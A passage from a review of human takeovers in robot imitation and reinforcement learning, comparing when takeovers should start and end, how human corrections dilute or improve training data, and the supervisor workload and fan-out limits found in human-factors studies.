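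| Task | Takeovers, simplified LazyDAgger | Takeovers, RND-DAgger | Result, simplified LazyDAgger | Result, RND-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 3,437 | 368 | 93.9% success | 94.4% success |
| HalfCheetah | 312 | 708 | reward of 2,314 | reward of 2,490 |
| Maze navigation | 1,238 | 1,214 | 57.5% success | 71.7% success |

In the racing game, RND-DAgger's takeovers were about nine times as long, but the policies performed almost equally well. On HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger had longer takeovers and lower reward, although the difference was within the spread between runs. In the maze, the takeovers were equally long on average, but RND-DAgger clearly did better. Takeover length therefore does not explain which method learned more in any of the three tasks. The states in which the supervisor acted probably mattered more, at least in the maze.

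Cai and colleagues compared their method, AIM, with ThriftyDAgger in their driving simulator and a simple grid world, training each method five times. They report that AIM succeeded more often with fewer expert steps. AIM also uses a different rule for requesting help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of takeover length either.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), the most recent test, used real robots controlled by a large vision-language-action model, with a person providing the takeovers. It compared ThriftyDAgger's takeover rule with one under which the robot requests help when its estimated progress on the task stalls or reverses. A general-purpose reward model estimates this progress from video. The four tasks included stacking blocks and moving bread from a toaster to a bowl.

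In this study, once the person took over, they finished the episode, whichever rule had requested help. Each round had a fixed budget of human actions. The test therefore leaves out ThriftyDAgger's rule for handing back control and mainly compares when takeovers start. After two rounds of training, average success over the four tasks rose from 49% to 64% with Reward-DAgger and to 53% with ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger did better on the bread task. With only 20 trials per task, the overall difference could be partly due to chance.

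Li and colleagues observed that ThriftyDAgger often interrupted attempts that were going well, especially in the early rounds. The person then spent the rest of the episode demonstrating something the robot could probably have done alone. Reward-DAgger rarely interrupted such attempts, but it has to wait for signs of failure, so a robot may repeat an unsuccessful grasp for several seconds before a person takes over.

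## When longer takeovers add little to learning

In the Reward-DAgger tests, an unnecessary request for help could leave a person demonstrating work the robot could already do. The same can happen at the end of a takeover if the person keeps steering after the robot has recovered. This extra control takes up the supervisor's time and may teach the robot nothing new. It might even slow learning, because the useful actions then make up a smaller share of the training data.

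### How extra actions dilute a correction

Under AutoIntervene's training procedure, a longer takeover could give the policy less practice at the correction. After each round of takeovers, Tang and Zhi draw two-thirds of the training examples from older data and one-third from the new takeovers. Suppose each new takeover has 60 actions that correct an error, followed by 60 that the robot could have performed itself. The corrections then supply a sixth of the training examples. If the person had handed back control after the first 60 actions each time, the corrections would have supplied a third, and the policy would have practised each corrective action twice as often.

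Dilution depends on how training samples the data. If every action is equally likely to be sampled and there are 30,000 older actions, the correction supplies about 0.2% of the examples with or without the extra 60 actions. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem for methods that reserve a fixed share of training for new takeovers.

The extra actions may also have some value. Mandlekar and colleagues found that training on the robot's own steps improved their policies, possibly because this kept the policies from changing too much between rounds. Human actions in familiar states might have a similar effect, but the robot's own steps would require no human steering.

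### Handing back control sooner

AutoIntervene tries to end each takeover as soon as the robot can continue. While the person steers, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and the system compares these proposals and the camera images with its stored successes. It searches stored successes from every stage of the task, because the person may have completed or undone a stage since taking over.

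AutoIntervene checks the robot's proposals 30 times per second and returns control to the robot when two in a row pass. To pass, a proposal must score above the worst 30% of scores from successful demonstrations that the policy did not train on, for both visual match and action match. The robot requests help only when either score falls in the worst 5% on two checks in a row, so, as in LazyDAgger, regaining control is harder than keeping it. But LazyDAgger requires the robot's actions to agree with those of the person steering, while AutoIntervene accepts any proposal that resembles a past success in a similar scene.

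That difference mattered in the moved-box test described earlier. Tang and Zhi's version of LazyDAgger requested help in four of the ten trials and never returned control, because the policy and the operator kept disagreeing during the recovery. AutoIntervene returned control correctly in all ten. The test covered one stage of one task, though, and the researchers adapted LazyDAgger themselves.

They also compared AutoIntervene with takeovers that the operator started and ended by hand. The comparison used seven two-armed tasks, including folding a towel and packing a box, and each policy started from 30 demonstrations. The table gives averages over all the tasks after two rounds of takeovers.

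| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Extra operator-control time per task | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 30.9% |
| Ten more complete demonstrations | 465.5 s | 56.0% |
| Manual takeovers | 179.9 s | 68.6% |
| AutoIntervene's takeovers | 122.9 s | 80.0% |

AutoIntervene used 32% less operator-control time than manual takeover, and its policies succeeded more often. Each success rate comes from 175 trials, 25 per task. If the two sets of policies were equally good, a gap this wide would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. That calculation doesn't include chance variation in data collection and policy training, which could be considerable.

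Tang and Zhi credit the gain to shorter recordings. People decide when to press the hand-back button, so they may keep steering through states that the policy already handles, and these actions dilute the correction. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because AutoIntervene also decided when takeovers began and its recordings may have started in more useful places. Without a count of takeovers, it is also unclear whether AutoIntervene saved time through shorter takeovers or fewer of them.

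Packing a towel into a box doesn't fit the explanation. AutoIntervene used more operator time than manual takeover on this task (112.3 seconds against 83.3), and its policy succeeded more often (84% of trials against 60%). However, the published first-round times for this task are identical to those for towel folding under both methods, which may be a copying error.

Researchers could test dilution more fairly, without any new human time, by cutting the manual recordings where AutoIntervene would have returned control. They would then train a second policy on the shortened recordings and compare it with the one trained on the full recordings.

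### When the person finishes the episode

When a takeover starts matters more in TimelyDAgger because the expert always finishes the episode. Starting earlier therefore makes the takeover longer and, if researchers fix the total number of human actions, allows fewer takeovers.

Suppose an episode takes 200 actions, the robot is weak only at actions 91 to 130, and the expert has 5,400 actions to spend.

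| Takeover starts at action | Takeover length | Number of takeovers | Human actions in the weak stage | Share of all human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 27 | 1,080 | 20% |
| 81 | 120 | 45 | 1,800 | 33% |
| 111 | 90 | 60 | 1,200, all in its second half | 22% |
| 151 | 50 | 108 | 0 | 0% |

Takeovers that start at action 81 give the most practice in the weak stage because they skip most of what the robot can already do and still cover the whole stage. Those that start at action 111 are shorter, but they omit the first half of that stage.

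The last column simplifies the supervision ratio, Zhao and colleagues' measure of relevance (useful human actions ÷ all human actions kept for training). Someone has to mark the weak stage by hand, which is feasible when researchers have deliberately made one stage unfamiliar, but in ordinary use nobody may know in advance which stage is weak.

To test timing directly, the team used a simulated task in which a robot opens a drawer and handles an object. The object was in an unfamiliar pose, so the robot needed help grasping it. The team collected takeovers at six fixed starting steps and trained a copy of the same policy on each set, with equal numbers of human actions and the same training settings. The autonomous success rate rose from 42% when the expert took over immediately to 78% when the takeover began at step 80.

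This is stronger evidence against long takeovers than the AutoIntervene comparison, because the amount of human data was the same. A later start is not always better, since a takeover that begins after the difficult stage can't demonstrate that stage. The best starting step depends on the task, and step 80 could be too late for a robot that struggles to open the drawer.

The researchers assumed that their scripted experts could complete the task from any of the tested starting points. A person might need several seconds to understand the situation, so the best time to ask a person for help would probably be earlier than the best time to ask a program.

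The team's wider comparison of 15 combinations of task and model, again with equal numbers of human actions, shows that starting too late can be worse than recording too much. Complete demonstrations, the longest possible recordings, produced better policies than takeovers triggered by failure in 12 of the 15 combinations, although many of the differences were small. TimelyDAgger did better than complete demonstrations in all 15. In a physical test of cable insertion, however, takeovers that people started themselves did better than complete demonstrations. Those results are weaker evidence because they come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

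Even a much higher supervision ratio could bring only a small gain in success rate. When the robot handled unfamiliar household objects, TimelyDAgger had a supervision ratio of 92% and a success rate of 52%, compared with 49% and 48% for complete demonstrations.

TimelyDAgger also learns from the start of each takeover. If the expert first reverses the robot's last movement, the system treats the takeover as too late and lowers its threshold for requesting help. If the policy would have done much the same as the expert over the first few actions, and there was no reversal, the system treats the takeover as too early and raises the threshold. The rule is

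new threshold = old threshold × exp(−βy),

where y is 1 for a late takeover, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the change. With β at 0.1, one late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10%. On the two simulated tasks where the team tested this adjustment, policies trained with it succeeded more often than policies trained with a fixed threshold.

### Going back before going forward

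Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, change what happens during a takeover as well as when it ends. They give the operator two rules:

1. Return the robot to a familiar earlier state, and then complete the current sub-task.
2. End the episode as soon as the takeover is over.

Suppose a robot is hanging up a shirt and catches the collar on the hanger. In an ordinary correction, the operator might free the collar and finish inserting the hanger from there. Under RaC, the operator first backs the hanger away to a position from which the robot has often started this step, and then inserts it.

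The first rule adds human actions that undo progress, so it can make the takeover longer. Hu and colleagues argue that these actions are worth recording because backing away is easier to learn than a precise insertion. Many positions are suitable for another attempt, while very few count as a finished insertion. A robot that can back away can also try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot recovers from 90% of its failed attempts, its chance of success is

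- 60% with one attempt
- 60% + 40% × 90% × 60% = 81.6% with up to two
- about 89% with up to three.

The second rule removes human actions from later sub-tasks. After a takeover, the robot starts the next sub-task from a state that the person helped to create. The robot might seldom reach such a state alone, so corrections from there may be less relevant. Ending the episode saves the budget for earlier sub-tasks, which the robot must complete to reach the later ones.

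In comparisons with matched data budgets, RaC consistently outperformed HG-DAgger-style collection and needed at most half as much data as complete demonstrations. Its final shirt-hanging policy, trained on five hours of data, succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials.

A simulated assembly task helps separate the effects of the two rules. Ending the episode after an ordinary correction worked better than letting the robot continue, which supports the second rule on its own. Under the first rule, operators recorded between one and two corrective actions for every recovery action, whereas without it the ratio rose from about three to about ten as training went on.

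Successful policies also performed more recoveries, but this doesn't prove that recovery caused the improvement, since later policies had more training of every kind. The budget also counts only recorded frames, not the time someone spends resetting the scene after each episode that ends early. If hanging the shirt back in its starting position takes longer than finishing the task, the second rule could save recorded frames but take more of the operator's time.

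Correcting a mistake may also not show the robot the behaviour that would have prevented it. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops an object while carrying it. The person's correction shows how to pick the object up again, but not how to carry it without dropping it. For errors like this, the study's operators finish the correction, return the scene to its state at the start of the episode, and demonstrate the whole task.

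These extra demonstrations helped most at the beginning. When the robot had to insert a marker into a holder, the policy succeeded in 38% of trials after one round with them and 14% without, but after the second round it succeeded in 47% with them and 48% without. When it had to place a nut on a peg, the extra demonstrations gave a smaller lead in the first two rounds, and results were similar by the third and fourth. Each complete demonstration replaced another episode in the budget, but it probably required more human steering than an episode with a short correction. Some of the early gain may therefore have come from extra human data.

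### Takeovers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a robot also has to discover which of its own actions lead to success. Human control can show it a solution but leaves it less time to practise. Ankile and colleagues tested this trade-off with HIL-SERL on a simulated task in which an arm places a square nut on a peg. An operator helped from the first step in one of three patterns. The last row of the table shows a run without an operator. The steps under robot control are calculated from the human-control shares.

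| Operator's pattern | Total steps | Operator hours | Human-control share | Steps under robot control | Autonomous success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent takeovers | 130,000 | 6.0 | 47.5% | about 68,000 | 0% |
| Sparse bursts | 130,000 | 3.3 | 22.9% | about 100,000 | 0% |
| Long takeovers | 90,000 | 2.7 | 51.3% | about 44,000 | 0% |
| No operator | 130,000 | 0 | 0% | 130,000 | 26% |

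None of the three patterns beat the run without an operator, even though the operator spent 12 hours on them in total. But these results are weak evidence about takeover length, because the sessions with long and frequent takeovers may have ended too soon to show whether the robot would learn. Without an operator, the robot usually needed about 80,000 training steps before it began to succeed. It had controlled only about 44,000 steps when the session with long takeovers ended, and about 68,000 with frequent takeovers.

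The session with sparse bursts is more informative because the team later continued it without an operator. Its policy reached 30% success after 200,000 steps, while the run that never had an operator took 150,000. The person controlled about 30,000 of the 200,000 steps, so the robot needed about 170,000 of its own. Most of the 50,000-step delay may therefore have come from lost practice time, and less from bad human data.

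An interface defect also affected this session. The gripper setting could carry over from one takeover to the next, so the gripper might open or close unexpectedly when a takeover began. This happened in 128 of 228 takeovers before the team fixed the problem. The defect also affected the session with frequent takeovers, but the team argue that it can't explain the failures because the session with long takeovers ran on corrected software and failed too. That session was the shortest, though, so it only weakly supports the argument.

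Help worked better once the robot had begun to learn. The team continued training with an operator from the 150,000-step point of the unassisted run, when the success rate was 36%. By 300,000 steps, the policy reached 94%, compared with 90% without help. This gap is about one standard error, and each condition had only one run. The operator may have sped up learning, since the policy first reached 80% after 210,000 steps instead of 250,000, but that took 3.1 operator hours.

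A harder version of the task placed the nut and peg over a much wider area. Help lasted 300,000 steps, and the operator controlled the robot for 44.9% of them. Near the end, 95% of training episodes succeeded with help, but the policy succeeded in only 2% of tests without it. A high success rate during supervised work can occur even when the policy has learned little.

### Human actions that don't help

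The case for longer takeovers depends on the additional human actions being good. In the eight-person *Q-OIL* study, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, although all eight had experience controlling robots remotely. The scores came from reference policies that the researchers trained separately for each task.

The researchers also estimated the ratio of the steps remaining to the goal after each action to the steps that would remain after the best available action. This ratio averaged 3.16 during takeovers and 1.91 during ordinary demonstrations, so people seem to steer less efficiently when they take over midway. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it started.

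These scores may be too low for some corrections. A person who grasps an object from the left could score badly because the reference policy learned to grasp it from the right. Someone who backs away further than necessary also loses progress by this measure, although RaC's results suggest that such movements can be useful training data. The participants could not rotate the gripper, which may also have made some corrections awkward.

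Q-OIL uses takeovers as hints about what to try. It gives the robot a small reward for steps under human control and a weak incentive to copy the human's actions. A second value estimate leaves out this reward, so the robot doesn't learn to value the mistakes that lead to a takeover. As takeovers become rarer, the extra reward has less influence. In a test with two robot arms putting a bottle into a backpack, Q-OIL completed the full task in 50% of trials, compared with 0% for a similar method without the reward. It also needed human control for 18.1% of training steps, while the other method needed it for 25.2%.

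Poor actions may come mostly at the start of a takeover, as *ROVE* found with humanoid robots. An operator has to match their whole body and both hands to the robot's current pose, and even experienced operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back before making progress. A policy trained on these takeovers with HG-DAgger often hesitated too, and on both tasks it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

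Such hesitation is a reason to avoid splitting one correction into several takeovers. Suppose a person needs 5 actions to adjust to the robot and 20 to correct an error. In a single takeover, 20 of the 25 actions are useful, or 80%. If the person splits the correction into four takeovers and has to adjust each time, only 20 of 40 are useful, or 50%. Steering for 20 actions longer than necessary in a single takeover wastes roughly as much effort, since only 20 of 45 actions are useful, or 44%.

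### More coverage from the same human time

Researchers can also try to get more variety from each takeover. IntervenGen, which Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates additional corrections automatically. Hu and colleagues group it with methods that create and filter recovery movements in simulation to widen the data's coverage. They note that these methods have been limited to simulation or to restricted transfers from simulation to real robots.

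If a peg misses its hole by 3 millimetres to the left and a person corrects it once, a program could simulate misses in other directions, adapt the correction to each, and keep the corrections that succeed, without taking more of the person's time. This works best for errors that differ mainly in position. It is harder for cloth or cable, where a small shift can require a different sequence of movements and a simulator may predict the result badly.

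A correction can also fade gradually after the person lets go. For example, if the person moves the gripper 5 millimetres to the left, the system could add 80% of that movement to the robot's next action, then 64%, and so on. Together, these movements would shift the robot by

5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25 millimetres.

Otherwise, the person would have to make five such movements. A fading correction needs no simulator and avoids an abrupt hand-back, but only the first action comes directly from a person. The later ones follow a formula, so they could push the gripper too far if the robot has already started to correct itself. This approach seems to suit a steady offset, but not an error that requires the robot to release an object and grasp it again.

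A third option is to change where episodes begin, without changing the takeovers. Ankile and colleagues found that 95% of one policy's failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. Mulligan therefore starts some episodes where the robot recently failed and others in the least explored parts of the workspace. With equal numbers of collection episodes, the full system scored 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger on three real tasks. Part of that lead came from a value function that helped the robot choose its actions. The operator also has to place the objects precisely, which takes time that the episode count doesn't include.

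### When to keep control and when to return it

Suppose the robot has recovered from an error, but may need help again after g more steps. If the person keeps control until then, that takes g human actions. If the person hands back control, there is a probability q that they will have to take over again. A second takeover adds two control switches, each with latency L, and a few actions, a, to readjust to the robot. Keeping control takes less human time on average when

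g < q(2L + a).

With L at 6 and a at 4, a person who is certain to be needed again should keep control if the next problem is fewer than 16 steps away. If the chance of being needed again is one in two, the limit falls to 8 steps, and at one in ten it is less than 2. Longer takeovers therefore make most sense early in training, when errors come close together, and where changing control takes a long time. As the robot improves, q falls and handing back sooner becomes better.

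The formula counts only human time, so the effect on learning can change whether the person should keep control. A person who is halfway through a precise insertion should usually finish it, because the robot has not yet been shown the rest. Returning control early is more attractive when the robot's proposals already resemble past successes, or when the number of human actions is fixed and some could be used for a correction elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, the robot also needs to practice on its own, which is another reason to return control.

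## Watching, interruption and mental workload

The choice between keeping control and handing it back depends partly on L, the time one control switch takes. Hoque and colleagues treat L as an unknown and calculate which method burdens the supervisor less at different values, so their papers don't include a measurement of it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have compared ways of supervising several robots or vehicles at once. The comparisons below show which arrangements were faster or more frustrating, but they don't provide a value for L in seconds.

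### Four costs that human actions miss

Suppose someone is writing an email when a chime signals that a robot needs help. The person takes 3 seconds to stop typing and turn to the controls, 6 seconds to work out what the robot was doing, 8 seconds to steer it out of trouble, and 12 seconds to remember what they were writing. The log records only the 8 seconds of human control, although the takeover took 29 seconds of the person's time.

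Switching latency in the burden formula covers three of these costs: stopping other work, understanding the robot's situation, and returning to that work. The formula leaves out a fourth cost, watching for errors.

### What human-factors studies have measured

*Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) measured several of these burdens in a simulated search for disaster victims. Participants looked for victims through the robots' cameras. The robots followed set paths and got into trouble at set points, where a person had to steer them to the next waypoint.

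In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots under three conditions. In one, they had to notice failures themselves from the camera images and a map. In another, a panel listed every robot in trouble. In the third, the panel showed failures in the order they arrived, each only after the person had dealt with the previous one.

People detected failures faster with the full panel than by watching, but they found no more victims. Their overall workload also did not differ on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire for rating how demanding a task was. This is probably because the panel removed only part of the watching, and people still had to watch the same cameras for victims.

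Watching can take up much of a session even when the robot often needs help. In the *MILE* study, ten people supervised a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. They intervened about 30% to 40% of the time and watched for the remaining 60% to 70%. Workload also depends on the number of machines. In *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles*, novices rated their workload higher as the number of vehicles increased, particularly from one to three. They were operating the vehicles' sensors as well as watching, so the ratings do not measure the workload of watching alone.

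The second experiment by Lewis and colleagues used eight robots and failures that took different amounts of time to fix. People fixed more failures with the full panel than when the system presented failures one at a time in order of arrival, but they also missed more victims. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing which robot to help took attention away from the search. People were also more frustrated with the full panel.

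After selecting a robot in these experiments, the person had to find it on the map by its colour or number and work out which way the robot and its camera were facing. Sometimes this meant driving it a little to see which way it moved. In the second experiment, people took longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot when the system presented failures in order of arrival than when they could choose. Lewis and colleagues interpret this as a loss of situation awareness, meaning knowledge of where the robot is, what it is doing and what is likely to happen next.

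The researchers suspected that the system was sending people to more distant robots, which would have been harder to make sense of. But in both experiments, the average distance between one selected robot and the next did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the cause remains unclear.

The robot also has to wait while the person gets their bearings. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) warn in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that waiting caused by human–vehicle interaction could lead to a system failure, so slow reorientation is a safety problem as well as a delay.

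Resumption lag is the time a person needs to return to the earlier task. *Team Task Switching* (McDonald et al., 2016) includes it in a conceptual framework for how people move between tasks and teams. The paper also draws on research showing that some kinds of task are more disruptive than others. A resumption lag measured in one job may therefore be a poor estimate for another. For example, a person may return to an email much faster than to a difficult calculation.

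### Ten people and three robots

The clock times above come from the ThriftyDAgger user study, which involved all four kinds of burden. Hoque and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each person supervised three simulated robots on the ring-and-peg task, using each of the four methods for 350 timesteps, in random order. In each timestep, every autonomous robot took one action, and the participant took one action with the robot they were helping.

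With the three robot-gated methods, participants played Concentration between requests, turning over cards to find matching pairs. Hoque and colleagues chose the game to represent work that needs continual focus, such as cooking a meal or writing a research paper. When the chime sounded, participants switched screens and helped the robots in the order of their requests, until no robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, participants did not play the game because they had to watch all three robots throughout.

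The table shows averages per participant. Human actions per takeover are calculated from the two rows above them.

| Measure | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198.0 | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Human actions per takeover | 19 | 11 | 22 | 23 |
| Robot successes | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no card game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
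| Idle timesteps per robot | not reported | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. The robots succeeded 80% more often than with the next best methods, and participants found 58% more card pairs than with LazyDAgger.

Idle time is the 1,050 timesteps available to three robots minus all human and robot actions. With SafeDAgger, this leaves about 115 timesteps, or 38.4 per robot, probably because one robot had to wait while the participant helped another. Since the simulation paused until the participant pressed a key, a slow response to the chime should not have added to it. Real robots would also have been idle while the person put down the cards and found the controls.

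After trying all four methods, participants rated the mental demand and frustration of each from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). These are two of the six items in the standard NASA-TLX. Hoque and colleagues present the ratings in a chart without stating the averages. Both ratings were similar for LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger. They complained that with SafeDAgger they could make little progress in the card game and the robot kept requesting help in very similar states.

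The comparison between HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger is the most informative about watching. Participants took over about equally often and for similar numbers of actions with both methods, and the robots succeeded equally often. But participants rated HG-DAgger, where they watched three robots, as more demanding and frustrating than LazyDAgger, where they played a memory card game with ten interruptions. Watching seems to have been harder than playing the interrupted game. HG-DAgger's sessions were also about three minutes longer, though, which may have contributed to the higher ratings.

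### Did longer takeovers make the difference?

LazyDAgger needed fewer than half as many takeovers as SafeDAgger but only 6% fewer human actions, so its takeovers were longer on average. Its robots also succeeded more often. The longer takeovers may have helped, but LazyDAgger also had a higher threshold for requesting help, a different hand-back rule and added noise. Hoque and colleagues did not vary these separately, so any of them could explain the extra successes. ThriftyDAgger's takeovers were about as long as LazyDAgger's, yet its robots succeeded far more often, so takeover length cannot explain the largest difference in the study.

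It is also unclear whether fewer interruptions helped people with their other work. Participants found 3.2 more card pairs with LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, but if the published spreads are standard deviations, that difference is smaller than its standard error. LazyDAgger also left participants more time for the card game. The following figures are based on the time in each session when participants were not steering a robot.

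| Method | Time not steering | Card pairs per minute of that time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 165 s | 6.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 194 s | 6.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 260 s | 7.6 |

Participants found pairs in a card-memory game equally fast with SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, even though SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often. Steering took about 1.9 seconds per action with both methods. If participants had needed a long pause to understand the situation at the start of each takeover, SafeDAgger's average time per action should have been higher, unless the timer left that pause out.

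Frustration, rather than slower work, is the clearest sign that frequent interruptions burdened the participants. A card game may be unusually easy to resume because the cards stay where they were. Someone interrupted while writing a research paper could lose much more time.

Ten people are enough to show large differences, such as the difference in takeovers between SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, but not small ones. Each session lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, so the study could not show what happens over a full shift. Attention tends to fade during a long, uneventful watch, and irritation with repeated requests may grow. The robots were simulated, so mistakes had no physical consequences. People responsible for an expensive machine might find watching and interruptions more stressful.

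### Learning when to ask for help

If watching is so demanding, a better rule for when the robot should request help could save a lot of effort. Cai and colleagues designed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) to learn such a rule from an expert's corrections. The expert watches the robot for the first two trajectories and steps in whenever its action differs too much from what the expert would do. After that, the robot decides when to request help.

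AIM trains a neural network to estimate how likely the expert is to object to an action. For each state s in which the expert has acted, the training targets for the network's output Q are

Q(s, expert's action) = −1, and

Q(s, robot's action) = +1 if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds ε.

If the expert steers left around a roadblock but the robot would drive straight, training pushes the value for driving straight towards +1. Once the robot also steers left, its action gets a value near −1.

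These targets cover only states in which the expert has acted. Cai and colleagues therefore add a second training rule that spreads the values to other states, including those before a correction. It pulls the value of each step towards 0.99 times the highest value available at the next step. A value of 1 at the roadblock becomes about 0.9 ten steps earlier, so the robot can request help before it makes the mistake. Without this rule, success in the driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

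The robot asks for help when the value for its proposed action exceeds the 95th percentile of the values for stored states in which it was in control. It regains control when the squared difference between its action and the expert's is no greater than the average difference over the states where the expert acted.

The percentile alone cannot make requests stop, because about 5% of stored states always lie above it. Requests become rarer only if the robot now meets such states less often. This seems to have happened on a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, where AIM requested no help after 4,000 steps, while ThriftyDAgger was still requesting it near these obstacles.

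In the main driving test, AIM and ThriftyDAgger each used about 2,000 expert steps. AIM's policy then succeeded in 82% of test drives and ThriftyDAgger's in 58%, while the expert succeeded in 84%. In the grid world, AIM used about 400 expert steps, 80% fewer than ThriftyDAgger's 2,000, and reached 63% success, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger.

Cai and colleagues summarise AIM's advantage over ThriftyDAgger as a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In the driving result, this figure matches the gain in success for the same effort, since AIM's 82% success rate is about 1.4 times ThriftyDAgger's 58%. The expert controlled 24% of all steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so the improvement was not a 40% cut in the expert's time in control.

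Cai and colleagues did not test whether these savings hold for people as well as for their neural-network expert, and they acknowledge that human demonstrations can be faulty. Their tables also omit the number of takeovers. AIM can return control after a single step of agreement, so a person might face many short interruptions even if they take few actions in total.

### When the robot does not ask

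A robot that decides when to request help can miss its own errors. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the car in front suddenly turned right in the driving simulator. The expert thought the robot needed help, but a rule based on disagreement within an ensemble of policies gave no warning. AIM flagged the danger, but its estimate also comes from training data, so it could miss a danger unlike any that the expert has corrected.

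Missed requests may also explain some of the failures in the ring-and-peg tests described earlier, where, with a person available, LazyDAgger completed 11 of 20 trials and ThriftyDAgger without its novelty test completed 12. The robot may also have regained control too early in some failed trials, and the totals do not show how many failures each cause produced. The full ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both completed all 20 trials, but a method that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so.

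Watchers make mistakes too. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report from their earlier research that people tend to step in sooner when a robot seems more competent, and sometimes correct it unnecessarily. People may also step in too late. *MILE* notes that they may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. Its model of their decisions is

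probability of a takeover = Φ(gain − c),

where the gain is how much better the person's action would be than the one they expect from the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gain of 1, the probability is 84% if c is 0 but only 16% if c is 2. Awkward controls could therefore reduce the number of takeovers simply because people let more errors pass.

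Removing the watcher saves attention but may cause more failures. In the ring-and-peg tests, a person using HG-DAgger watched about 104 robot steps per trial. LazyDAgger removed that watching but failed in 45% of trials. If the watching time could have gone to other work, and the small difference in steering time is ignored, LazyDAgger takes less human time as long as dealing with a failure takes less than

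104 ÷ 0.45 = 231 steps,

or about eight minutes at two seconds per step. Putting a dropped ring back takes far less than that, so even a robot that often fails without asking could save human time on this task. If a failure could break the robot or injure someone, a much lower rate of missed requests might still be too high.

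## How takeovers limit the number of robots one person can supervise

A person who doesn't have to watch the robots can supervise several and go to whichever one signals for help. How many they can supervise depends on how long a robot runs alone, how long each takeover lasts, and how long it takes to switch to a robot and back.

### An upper limit on robots per person

Let U be the time a robot runs alone between takeovers and I the takeover length. L is the switching latency, here for the whole round trip. Each robot repeats a cycle that lasts U + L + I and needs the person for L + I of it. If requests never overlap and the person goes straight from one robot to the next, the largest number of robots that person can serve is

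(U + L + I) ÷ (L + I).

With U at 95 steps and I and L at 5 each, the limit is 105 ÷ 10 = 10.5, so one person can supervise ten robots. If the robots need half as many takeovers and each lasts twice as long, U becomes 190, I becomes 10 and L stays at 5. The limit then rises to 205 ÷ 15, or about 13.7.

The person performs 5% of the actions in both cases, so the whole gain comes from switching less often. If switching took no time, both patterns would allow 20 robots. Merging takeovers further can raise the limit toward 20 but not above it.

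The gain also depends on the robot running alone for longer afterwards. If takeovers double in length but the robot still needs help after 95 steps, the limit falls to 110 ÷ 15 = 7.3 robots. The robot would have to run alone for at least 142.5 steps to keep the limit from falling.

The calculation is more than twenty years old. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits Olsen and Goodrich with proposing it in 2003 under the name fan-out, which is

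(neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long it takes to deal with the robot. Setting neglect time to U and interaction time to L + I gives the limit above.

Measured fan-out has often been low. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. If fan-out is the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, the robot that could plan took up about 43% of that time and the other about 60%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes simulated search tasks by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight robots. Olsen and Wood expected that number to vary greatly with the task.

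*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of how busy one operator would be with ten robots in training, projected from timing one robot on four tasks.

| Task | Robot's running time | Takeover time | Operator's time taken up by ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |

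At these rates, one person could in theory supervise between 32 and 118 robots. This estimate leaves out switching time, which could lower it substantially. If the 42 seconds on the test-tube task came from five takeovers, and each added 20 seconds for switching to the robot and back, ten robots would need 104% of the operator's time.

### While one robot gets help, others wait

The limit is optimistic because several robots can need help at once. A simple queueing model shows by how much. Suppose requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, one person answers them in order, and every takeover occupies that person for S steps, including switching. Let ρ be the share of time the person is busy.

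A robot that asks for help finds the person busy with probability ρ, and on average half of that takeover remains. It also has to wait for the robots ahead of it. If the average wait is W, there are on average ρW ÷ S robots in the queue, and each needs S steps. So

W = ρS ÷ 2 + ρW, which gives W = ρS ÷ (2(1 − ρ)).

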